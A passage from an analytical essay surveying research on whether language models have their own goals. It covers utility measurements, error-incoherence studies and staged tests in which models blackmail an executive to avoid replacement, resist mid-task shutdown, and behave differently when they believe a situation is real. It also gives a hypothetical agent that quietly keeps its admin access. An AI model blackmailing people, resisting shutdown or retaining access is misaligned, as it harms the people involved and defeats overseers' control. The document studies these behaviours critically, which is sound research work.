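Training can also change a model's wording for reasons unrelated to how useful that wording is. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), researchers taught a model to answer one group of science questions and refuse another when it reasoned in English, and to do the reverse when it reasoned in Chinese. They then used reinforcement learning on the group it refused in English, without rewarding either language. The model switched to Chinese on both groups, because Chinese happened to go with the rewarded behaviour. An observer who saw only the end of this training might have looked for a hidden reason why the model preferred Chinese.

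*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding a model for correct answers does not ensure that its answers depend on its written reasoning, or that the reasoning can be used to check them. A model might write a readable argument but reach its answer some other way.

All of this concerns methods, mostly how a model writes down its work. Reasoning text lets people check an agent's decisions, much as a doctor's notes let a colleague check hers. Illegible notes are not a sign that the doctor means her patients harm, and drift in reasoning text does not give an agent strange goals. But drift would make such goals harder to notice if the agent had them.

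### Concepts without a human counterpart

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, raise the possibility that some of a model's thoughts have no human equivalent, whereas private shorthand could be just a code for ordinary thoughts. They define a xeno-representation as a distinction that a model represents and uses but that people have no adequate concept for. This idea goes further than Pachocki's essay and fits poorly with the persona selection model.

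Their main formal argument is that a model has far more properties than people could describe briefly. A model is in some internal state at each moment, and each property, such as "the model is thinking about Paris" or "the next word is a plural noun", corresponds to the set of states in which it is true. If there are N possible states, there are 2 to the power of N sets, so a tiny network with ten on-off switches has 1,024 states and about 10³⁰⁸ properties. With an alphabet of 30 characters, people could write only about 10¹⁴⁸ different descriptions of up to 100 characters, most of them gibberish, so almost none of these properties has a short description. If the states form a continuous range, as in an idealised network, there are more properties than finite descriptions of any length, by a theorem of the mathematician Georg Cantor.

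The mathematics is sound, but it would apply equally to a row of ten light switches, which nobody thinks has concepts beyond human understanding. Nearly all the sets in the count are arbitrary lists of states with nothing in common, so they would be useless to a network and training would not favour them. Pierucci and colleagues recognise this. They count a pattern as a representation only if it reliably tracks something and affects what the model does next, and they say that whether trained models contain any xeno-representations is an empirical question. The counting argument shows only that there are enough possible states for such representations to exist.

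The better argument is their second, that researchers mostly find human concepts in language models because those are the concepts they look for. Researchers choose a concept such as refusal or deception, collect examples of it, and search the network for a matching pattern. Even when they start without a target, they usually judge a pattern by whether someone can give it a sensible label. Failing to find non-human concepts with these tools is therefore only weak evidence that the models have none.

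Pierucci and colleagues propose reversing the order, so that researchers first find a stable pattern that recurs across many inputs, then change it to see whether the model's behaviour changes consistently, and only then ask what it means. If the effects were stable but every proposed meaning kept failing, the pattern would be a candidate xeno-representation. In one of their hypothetical examples, a pattern responds to a deceptive promise, a misleading cadence in a piece of music, an exception in a legal rule and a late branch in a computer program. "Violated expectation" comes close to describing it, but the model might be tracking something more exact. They report no actual xeno-representation.

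They also don't make clear whether a concept that people lack is one they are incapable of having or one they don't currently have. AlphaZero's ideas might have fit the second meaning until the grandmasters learned some of them. Only the first meaning would leave people permanently unable to understand a model, and failing to find a label for a concept so far can't show that people are incapable of having it. Chess may also be a favourable case for learning a model's concepts, since the grandmasters had spent their lives playing it and could see at once whether a plan worked.

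Intelligence unlike our own might be more likely to develop among agents that learn together. Pierucci and colleagues cite research by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents that already communicated in human language drifted away from it when training rewarded them for success at a joint task. The agents needed only to understand one another. Over a long period, such training could favour distinctions that help machines coordinate but that no person has ever needed. So far this is a reasonable guess about training, not a finding about any present system.

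These systems would not necessarily have strange goals. Pierucci and colleagues point out that a xeno-representation need not itself be a goal. An agent could choose its actions using an unnamed distinction that combines oversight, available tools and uncertainty, and still be trying to fix a website. They worry that safety tests, which look for dangers people have already named, such as deception and power-seeking, might miss one that depends on a distinction nobody has named.

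### The words inside a model

Anthropic has provided the most detailed recent evidence that much of a model's reasoning uses familiar concepts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model's internal activity that the model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in activity at one point inside the network would alter the chance of each word appearing, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged this effect over a thousand varied texts to separate the model's general readiness to say a word from effects specific to one sentence. For a given state of the network, the lens gives a list of words the model is disposed to say. They named the corresponding part of the model's activity the J-space.

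When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. As the count went on, the lens showed "thoughts" and "consciousness", along with "halfway" and "done", two words that appeared in neither the request nor the reply. In other tests, the lens showed that a model had detected a bug in some code or identified what a protein does from its chemical sequence. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning, so these word-like representations contribute to the model's reasoning rather than only describing it.

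The work takes its name from a theory of the human brain. According to the theory, a small amount of information enters a shared "global workspace" and becomes available for speech and deliberate thought, while most processing happens outside it. For example, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) notes that we can describe a plan about where to go shopping but not the constant adjustment of our posture. In the commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, see several close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace, as well as limits to the comparison. They wrote it after several rounds of discussion with a member of Anthropic's team, which changed its own report partly in response.

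The similarity is more in function than in machinery. Activity in the brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back and forth between regions, whereas information in a language model passes through the layers in one direction for each token. Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not claim to have found the brain's architecture in a language model. In terms of the distinction between methods and concepts, Claude does something recognisable using concepts people share, but with machinery different from the brain's.

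The J-space cannot refute the xeno-representation hypothesis, however, because the lens only finds concepts that match a single token in the model's vocabulary. A distinction without a name would either show up as a misleading mixture of words or not show up at all. Most of the model's internal features also lie outside the J-space. These features are not necessarily exotic, since a model also has to keep track of ordinary things like parts of speech and the length of a line of text. People have no words for most of what their own brains do either, so the lack of a word for a feature does not by itself make it alien.

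The J-space findings bear on where to look for danger. If models deliberate mainly with nameable concepts, a harmful plan that takes several steps of reasoning should leave traces that people can read, even when the model does not write the plan down. In a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". These are ordinary concepts used for a harmful aim, whereas AlphaZero's strangest ideas served only to win at chess.

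## Attempts to measure whether models have goals of their own

The worry about hostile goals assumes that an agent has goals at all, and researchers mostly have to judge this from its behaviour. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) contrasts a thirsty animal, which will travel a long way to find water, with a ball, which rolls wherever someone pushes it, and a river, which does nothing to refill itself when it runs dry. On this view, something has a goal if it acts to reach a certain state and counteracts whatever drives it away.

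An agent with a goal of its own should make consistent choices in different settings, persist when obstacles appear, and do things that its current instructions don't explain. An agent asked to speed up a website may be consistent and persistent, trying another fix if the first one fails, but the request explains everything it does. Suppose the agent also copied its notes to an outside server, did the same when another customer gave it a spreadsheet to tidy, and looked for a second server when someone blocked the first. If no instruction mentioned a server, it would be reasonable to say the agent had a goal of its own, wherever that goal came from. A habit would not meet this standard. Many chat models are polite without being told to be, but they don't work around obstacles to stay polite.

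### Turning choices into a scale of values

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make consistent choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models, asked which state of the world each model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They swapped the order of the options and usually repeated each question ten times.

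They then looked for a scale that could account for the answers. Their statistical model gives each outcome an average utility μ, which represents how strongly the language model favours it, and a variance σ², which allows for wavering. The chance that the language model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%.

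Suppose every outcome has a variance of one half, so that the square root is always 1. A model chooses a kayak over $10 in 84% of its answers, and a fall in poverty over a kayak in 93%. The kayak must then lie 1 unit above the $10, and the fall in poverty 1.5 units above the kayak. With the $10 at zero, the three utilities are 0, 1 and 2.5. The gap of 2.5 gives a prediction for the comparison we haven't used: the model should choose the fall in poverty over the $10 about 99% of the time. If it does, one scale fits all its answers, but if it mostly chooses the $10, its preferences are circular and no scale can fit them.

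Deciding each pair by coin toss would produce such circles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. Larger models also had firmer preferences, and a single scale predicted their answers better. They valued a gamble at roughly the average value of its possible results, weighted by probability. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option they had rated highest more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models develop real value systems as they get larger.

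### What the scale implies about lives

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people in each outcome and fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Mazeika and colleagues used these curves to work out how many lives in one group GPT-4o treated as equal to one life in another. It traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They say the model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly.

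These ratios can make a weak preference look extreme. Suppose a is 0.2 for both countries and the curve for Japanese lives is 0.46 higher. The exchange rate is then e^(0.46/0.2), or about ten to one, even though the model would save one Japanese person over one American only 68% of the time. It would also save ten Americans over one American only 68% of the time, so its main peculiarity would be how little it responds to numbers. If a were 1, the same exchange rate would mean that the model chose the Japanese person 99% of the time. Even the weaker preference would be serious discrimination in a system that decided who received medical aid, but it would be weak evidence that the model wants Americans to die.

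### Whether the preferences survive rewording

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object that preferences of this kind shift with the wording and format of the question. This is a real danger with forced choices, because the model can't answer that two lives count equally. When GPT-4o has no firm preference, it tends to answer "A" whatever the letter stands for, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". A researcher who always listed Japan first could mistake this tendency for a view about whose lives are worth more.

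Mazeika and colleagues anticipated this problem, so they swapped the options. They argue that a model forced to choose shows indifference by always picking the same letter, and their scale predicted new answers better when they counted such cases as ties. They also translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, changed the labels and placed the question after a long software task. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these variations.

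That is a good reply for the ranking as a whole, which contains easy comparisons such as a kayak against an asteroid strike, but a weaker one for close comparisons between lives. Suppose the true utilities have a standard deviation of 1.5, and each wording adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. Utilities from two wordings would then correlate at 0.96, yet a typical outcome would move by about 0.4 units between wordings, nearly as much as the gap behind the ten-to-one ratio in the example above. So the broad order is probably a fact about the model, but individual exchange rates need much more testing.

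It is also unclear whose preferences these are. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The same model can therefore produce different utilities depending on the role it is asked to play, and its usual ones may describe only the Assistant character.

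The content of that scale also looks largely human. Models' values became more alike as the models got larger, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. GPT-4o also discounted future money along a hyperbolic curve, as people tend to. However, larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which someone had reversed the model's strongest preferences. This could be an early sign of a system that protects its goals, but Mazeika and colleagues say it does not show models resisting such changes. To show that, a model would have to act to prevent the change when it had the chance.

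### Systematic and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at mistakes instead of preferences. They reasoned that a system which competently pursues the wrong goal should keep producing the same wrong result, whereas a confused system should produce a different result each time. They ran each model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

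Error = Bias² + Variance

Error incoherence = Variance / Error

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. Error incoherence ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes come entirely from variance.

Take a programming task with two automatic tests, in which a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The error is the average squared distance from a perfect result. Three invented agents might perform as follows:

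| Agent | Passes test 1 | Passes test 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same test | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes each test half the time | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Passes each test nine times in ten | 90% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The first two agents fail equally often but in different ways. The third is by far the best, yet it has the highest error incoherence, because the measure depends on the make-up of the errors, not their number.

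Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and questions about risky traits such as a wish to survive. The models also worked as agents on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems to solve with tools. The tests took place in summer 2025, so none of the models is current.

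In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had about the same success rate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more scattered. Similarly, SWE-bench runs with more actions than usual for a given task were less consistent in which tests they passed. But giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may often be a sign that a model has lost track of the problem.

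Model size had a less regular effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions their errors became somewhat more scattered, though this trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

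### Why the kind of error matters

Errors tend to cancel out unless they consistently go in the same direction. If 10,000 agents each mistakenly raise a company's prices by one cent, the total change is $100. If each agent is equally likely to raise or lower them by one cent, the typical total is about $1. A consistent error can therefore move the world towards a particular result, as a system with a hostile goal would.

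Scattered errors are like industrial accidents. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. Such accidents don't cancel out, because another agent's opposite mistake can't undo a meltdown. Tests can also miss them. An error that occurs once in a thousand attempts has only a 3% chance of appearing in 30 attempts, while one that occurs every time will appear in the first. Averaging many answers reduces the variance, but it can't restore a file that an agent has already deleted.

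Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to look like accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They still take consistent error seriously, because if developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will pursue it more reliably. They therefore want more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals.

### What scattered errors say about goals

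Critics on the forum LessWrong think this conclusion goes far beyond the measurements. The post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, by the user RobertM, gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, even though it almost never fails. Such a model could pursue a harmful plan very effectively. A commenter on the post also notes that randomness can be part of a good strategy, since a skilled player in many games has to be unpredictable.

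The post also points out that consistent errors can come from a lack of ability. For example, the GPT-5 agent in METR's tests always succeeded on about a third of one group of tasks and always failed on another third. If it succeeded half the time on the rest, its error incoherence under the formula would be about 17%, and five sixths of its error would count as bias. But the most likely reason an agent fails the same task every time is that it can't do it, so a low incoherence score is not a sign of a hidden goal.

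A high score doesn't prove that a model has no goal of its own. Hägele and colleagues measure bias as the distance from a known correct answer, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can measure about open-ended or hidden goals. A system that concealed its aims during tests would give good answers with a few scattered mistakes. A defender of the study replies in the comments that a capable system with the wrong goal should usually choose the same best action, so scattered failures are evidence against such a goal. This seems right, but the defender's side also calls the evidence "extremely weak".

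Hägele and colleagues also argue that hardly any possible systems of this general type would pursue a fixed goal. RobertM replies in a post, using words credited to Claude Opus 4.5, that hardly any of them would write grammatical English either. Companies nevertheless train models to write English, and now also train them to finish long tasks.

There are also doubts about the main result. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers to a question than a short one. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. RobertM's post notes that incoherence fell on four of five groups of questions as model size increased in the Gemma 3 family. One of the hot mess paper's researchers replied that they agreed with some of the criticism and would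 revise the work. The later version uses the narrower term "error incoherence", and the researchers' blog post now describes the link with model intelligence as inconsistent.

Even if capable systems stay somewhat incoherent, they may not be weak. *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment* reports study co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's suggestion that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If total capability grew tenfold while that share fell by half, the system would be five times as effective.

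The study by Hägele and colleagues need not contradict *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika and colleagues found that consistency grew with scale. Mazeika's team measured one-letter answers about what a model prefers, while Hägele's team measured whether a model's work turns out the same way twice. An agent might give the same answer whenever anyone asked what it valued, but act on that answer unreliably over a task of several hundred steps.

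### Whether a borrowed goal is enough

Heylighen thinks there is little point in measuring a language model's own goals, because it has none. Living things must feed and repair themselves, and evolution has given them inner mechanisms that guide them towards survival, such as a dislike of bitter tastes that keeps them from eating poison. A language model doesn't maintain itself, and if its power fails, it does nothing to restore it. Companies select models for their usefulness to customers, which favours flattery over domination. Heylighen calls such systems "allotelic", meaning that their goals come from someone else. They may form intermediate goals, but only to achieve what a user wants.

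Heylighen also rejects the orthogonality thesis for language models. If every word of a 500-word answer could be any of 10,000 words, there would be 10^2000 possible answers, far too many to compare. A model instead goes straight to continuations that people would find plausible, and in doing so it absorbs the values of the people who wrote its training data. He therefore sees zero chance that a language model would propose making paperclips out of human flesh, except perhaps because it had read about Bostrom's example.

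The exception is larger than he allows. Human writing is full of criminals and murderous machines, and Claude Opus 4's secret paperclip goal and emergent misalignment both suggest that a model can take on such characters. Another weakness of the argument about 10^2000 answers is that it only rules out a system that compares every possible plan. A burglar doesn't do that either, and an agent that needs access to a database only has to think of looking for a password.

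Heylighen's claim is more convincing for a language model by itself than for an agent. He points out that the model is active only while it processes an input, and that deleting a conversation removes every trace of it. But an agent's harness can preserve its notes and objective for weeks, and its tools let it respond to obstacles. Such an agent meets Heylighen's own description of goal-directed behaviour, because it counteracts disturbances. A commenter on RobertM's post similarly allows that coherence might come from the right harness or from later training, even if it doesn't emerge as models grow.

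Heylighen could reply that the goal still belongs to the user, and in a simple case he would be right. But an agent can do as much damage defending a user's goal as defending its own. Heylighen accepts that an AI trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. He expects guardrails, which train a model to refuse unethical requests and steps, to prevent such obvious wrongs.

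Memory can also lead an agent to keep pursuing a goal after the person who set it has stopped wanting it. Suppose the website agent writes in its notes that it must keep its administrator access because the database repair depends on it. The repair ends, the owner sells the shop, and the new owner asks the agent to review the site's security. The agent reads its old notes and leaves its own access off the list of accounts to close. If someone closes the account anyway, it asks another service for a new one. The new owner's instructions don't explain this behaviour, and the old owner no longer wants anything from the agent. This can happen without a strange goal emerging in training, and someone who tested the model without its notes would find nothing wrong.

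## Blackmail and resistance to shutdown in staged tests

A model can say what it prefers without facing any consequences, so researchers have put agents in invented situations to see what they do when acting on a goal would hurt someone. Anthropic let agents read the email of an executive who had a secret and was about to replace them. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, interrupted agents mid-task with a notice that they were about to shut down. Many models blackmailed the executive, and several got around the shutdown, much as instrumental convergence would predict. Researchers disagree about how much of this behaviour came from the models and how much from the experimental setup.

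### The assistant that read the emails

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study of June 2025, the model plays Alex, an AI that oversees email at a fictional company, Summit Bridge. The philosopher Mariana Lins Costa describes the plot in *The Ghost in the Grammar* (2026). Alex's standing goal is to promote American industrial competitiveness. It learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle will replace it at 5 p.m. that day with a system that takes a more global view, and that Kyle is having an affair with an employee. Alex can send messages without anyone's approval, and in one run it told Kyle that the board would receive the details of his affair unless he cancelled the replacement. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*, the researchers had also told Claude Opus 4 to consider the long-term consequences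 of its actions for its goals.

In the first version, Claude Sonnet 3.6 operated a real computer. Anthropic then rewrote the scenario as plain text so that it could repeat the test many times and include other companies' models. It tested 16 models, as Willison notes in *Agentic Misalignment*, a blog post about the study. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest blackmail rate, 96%. The rate was 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

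Alex has two possible motives in this story, since being replaced would end both its operation and its work for American industry. Anthropic therefore tested the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals separately as well as together. Either one was enough to produce blackmail, which almost disappeared when neither was present. Some models blackmailed Kyle when only their continued operation was at stake, which suggests a wish to survive, but that can't be the whole explanation because they also did it when nobody was going to replace them. Explicit instructions against this kind of conduct did not stop it.

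Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was in a test before it acted. The model blackmailed Kyle far more often in the runs where it wrote that the situation was real. This might mean that models behave better when they think someone is checking, so tests would understate the danger. However, Anthropic didn't assign the model a belief in each run. The model reached its conclusion while reasoning about the plot, and if that reasoning got caught up in the story, the model might be more likely both to call the situation real and to carry the story through to a dramatic ending.

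Anthropic said it had repeatedly revised the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely, and had tried to imply that blackmail was the only way to protect the model's goals. In one version, Alex has just earned the company a 15% profit after losses of 12%. Staff doubt Kyle's character and have already failed to talk him out of the replacement, and neither he nor the chief executive can be reached before the deadline. Anthropic defends this as red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before they cause harm. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but a 96% blackmail rate is a result for one kind of staged scenario, and doesn't estimate how often models would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

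### A shutdown notice in the middle of a task

Palisade's test used a much simpler scenario. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls it the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. Jeremy Schlatter and his colleagues at Palisade gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model saw a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

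Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had been told to finish the problems and had no reason to think the shutdown served any purpose. When the researchers told the models in advance to allow a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when also told to comply even if this interfered with its current task, and 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

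In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the company's interpretability researchers argue that the models were confused about which of two orders came first. They rebuilt the test and ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 attempts at each version:

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
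| Instruction that shutdown comes before everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% in the first row looks worse than it is. Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to hand in the answers early or save them, whereas Palisade counted only successful resistance. Gemini's written reasoning also suggests it was confused. In 89% of the cases where it failed to comply despite an advance instruction, its reasoning raised the question of whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. With the clarified instructions, o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini also complied every time, in over 500 attempts each.

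Palisade's researchers replied that they never claimed the models wanted to survive. They also think resistance comes largely from something like a drive to complete the task. But they disagree about how well clear instructions solve the problem, since some models in their tests resisted even after being told that shutdown took priority over all other instructions. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own version of the test and confirmed that it worked less well than DeepMind's wording. It did not test Grok 4, the model that had resisted most.

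Palisade also argues that researchers who try enough prompts can probably find one that removes a given behaviour, and that with enough scenarios they can find one that produces it. It therefore matters how hard they had to search. Palisade says it found resistance to shutdown on about its second attempt, while Anthropic revised its blackmail story many times. By that measure, the shutdown result is more worrying, even though resisting shutdown to finish a maths problem is much less serious than blackmail.

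The two teams' agreement about a drive to finish tasks still leaves open whether the models also care a little about survival. Suppose that a model gives weight T to finishing its task, S to staying in operation and O to obeying the shutdown instruction, and that it resists when

T + S > O

Moving the shutdown to the end of the task makes T zero. Perfect compliance then shows that S is smaller than O, but not that S is zero. With O at 5 and T at 4, a model with an S of 2 would resist in the middle of the task and comply at the end. A model with an S of zero and a T of 6 would do the same. Google DeepMind accepts that its results are consistent with a mild preference for self-preservation. The results do seem to rule out a strong preference in this setting, because a model that cared greatly about survival should have resisted when it learned that it would be wiped.

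In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one critic says the ambiguity explanation doesn't address why people worry about shutdown. In the critic's view, a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths has reasoned exactly as instrumental convergence predicts. A clear instruction can outweigh that reasoning in one case, but developers can't write an instruction against every harmful step that might be useful for some goal. The critic also expects such reasoning to become stronger as companies train models on longer tasks. One of the post's researchers replies by distinguishing a narrow form of self-preservation, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt its current task, from a general tendency to preserve itself learned in training. He thinks the narrow form explains everything in the test.

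The researcher is right about the evidence, since a general tendency isn't needed to explain the test results. But the critic is right that the narrow form can be dangerous by itself. An owner who asks an agent to repair a database and also to stop work at six o'clock has given two orders that may conflict, and probably hasn't thought about which should take priority. Google DeepMind calls this accident risk and uses "misalignment" only for a model that follows its own agenda. If misalignment also includes using means that nobody intended, an agent that avoids its shutdown to finish the repair is misaligned.

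Thorstad gives four reasons why Palisade's study offers little support for the larger claim that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The models weren't doing anything harmful when they resisted. The study used a single task. Most of the resistance after explicit instructions to allow shutdown came from one of the 13 models. Google DeepMind's clearer wording removed the resistance in the models it tried. He adds that a system which values human welfare would have a reason to accept shutdown if it was about to cause a disaster, but wouldn't have that reason while solving a maths problem.

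These are good reasons not to infer a risk of catastrophe directly from how models behave on maths problems. The first reason is weaker when the two sets of experiments are considered together, because in one of Anthropic's scenarios a model could let a person die, and some models did. Researchers can also only stage a catastrophe, and evidence from a real one would come too late. Thorstad's point about clear instructions may be less reassuring for agents than for chat models, since an agent that works for days will meet many conflicts that its instructions don't cover.

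### Clever apes and missing controls

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws a warning from the history of ape language research. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, which convinced many people that she could invent phrases. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes. But Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was mostly a repeated demand for an orange, and when Terrace reviewed recordings of the signing, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

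Summerfield and colleagues think that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, is making similar mistakes. One is relying on anecdotes. In one often-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely claimed to be blind to get him to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots. People who tell the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In another study, researchers counted surprising chess moves as possible attempts to cheat, although such moves may just be bad.

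Many of the studies also lack a proper comparison. A model told both to solve every problem no matter what and to shut down has contradictory instructions, and it may waver between them. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model an equally contradictory but harmless task, such as recommending one dessert after being told that another is better. If it wavers just as much, the shutdown story only makes ordinary wavering look menacing. Google DeepMind's version with the shutdown at the end is a related control. It keeps the shutdown but removes the contradiction, and the resistance disappeared. The dessert test would be useful too, but finding equal wavering might not be reassuring, because an agent that gives an order to stop no more weight than a trivial instruction would still be hard to stop.

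They object to the blackmail study in particular because its story blocked other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. It therefore shows that models can produce blackmail, but reveals little about how often they would do so elsewhere. One of the study's researchers replied that he agreed with much of the paper, including its call for better controls, but rejected the suggestion that Anthropic had hidden the artificial set-up in an appendix. He also argued that a study's purpose determines which controls it needs. A claim about how often models misbehave is worthless without a comparison, but the purpose of a red-teaming study is to refute the claim that a model always follows its rules, and one clear violation is enough for that.

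This reply works for the study Anthropic ran, but less well for the way people quote it. If researchers try 100 stories, and each has only a 3% chance of producing a high rate of blackmail, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. The rate they report may be accurate for that story, but we would learn more about how models usually behave from the number of stories they discarded.

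The two sides disagree most about language. Summerfield and colleagues object to words such as "willing" and "pretending" because a model can play many parts and has no single identity that could hold a belief or a wish. They compare it to an actor who plays a gangster, whom nobody would assume to be violent at home. The researcher from the blackmail study answers that this is a reason to use such words, because if models play characters, those characters have beliefs and desires, and the safety of the character that most users meet matters a great deal. This is the reasoning of the persona selection model, and it seems the better position, provided that researchers say which character they mean, since Alex and the ordinary Claude assistant may not behave alike.

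### Bargaining as people do

If the blackmailer is a character, its likely origin is human writing. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) traces blackmail to the ways people deal with one another. It uses a theory by the anthropologist Alan Fiske, who sorted human relationships into four basic forms: sharing as members of a group, deferring to authority, taking equal turns, and trading at a price. Blackmail combines authority with trade, because the blackmailer dictates terms as a superior would but offers silence in exchange. The paper places blackmail at the far end of a range that also includes ultimatums, unequal treaties and take-it-or-leave-it contracts.

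A model trained on human writing learns this whole range. It usually cooperates because cooperation dominates everyday text, and post-training strengthens that tendency. But Sornette and colleagues argue that post-training only changes how readily each pattern appears, without erasing any. A model that holds a damaging secret, faces a powerful opponent and has no other way out will tend to do what people in such positions have often done. On this account, the danger comes from agents repeating familiar human tactics faster and on a much larger scale, which requires neither alien goals nor feelings of their own.

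The account fits the blackmail study well, since the emails contained all the ingredients, and removing the conflict and the threat removed most of the blackmail. It is less convincing when it treats blackmail and hard bargaining as different only in degree. A supplier who threatens to stop selling is free to do so, while a blackmailer demands something in return for not doing deliberate harm. Human writing often condemns blackmail, and models must have learned that too. Sornette and colleagues also expect attempts to remove such behaviour to remain fragile, which later experiments can test.

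Costa goes further and denies that there was a blackmailer. Following Nietzsche, she argues that grammar requires a subject for every verb, so when a threatening email appears, we assume that someone decided to write it. In her view, the experiment measured how likely a certain ending was after a certain story. She points out how often betrayal occurs in the emails. Kyle betrays his wife and breaks his own rule about keeping private matters off the company's system, and the company abandons the American interests it had promised to serve, so a threat from Alex continues the pattern. She argues that giving the model a name and a position makes self-preservation even more likely, because characters in human writing usually want to go on living. She reads a line from one model's reasoning, "Self-preservation is critical", as what we would expect a character like Alex to think.

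Costa's other case is the Claude model that ran a small shop and promised to deliver goods wearing a blazer and tie. Its instructions said it was emailing suppliers, but it found out that the messages were going through an internal chat service and that much of its business was therefore staged. It then claimed to have signed a contract at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon Simpsons. Costa suggests that the model, given a contradictory mixture of fact and fiction, produced more of the same. It recovered on 1 April by inventing a meeting at which someone explained that the whole thing had been an April Fool's joke. She concludes that the real danger is this incoherence combined with people's habit of seeing a person behind it, particularly when armies and companies rely on these systems.

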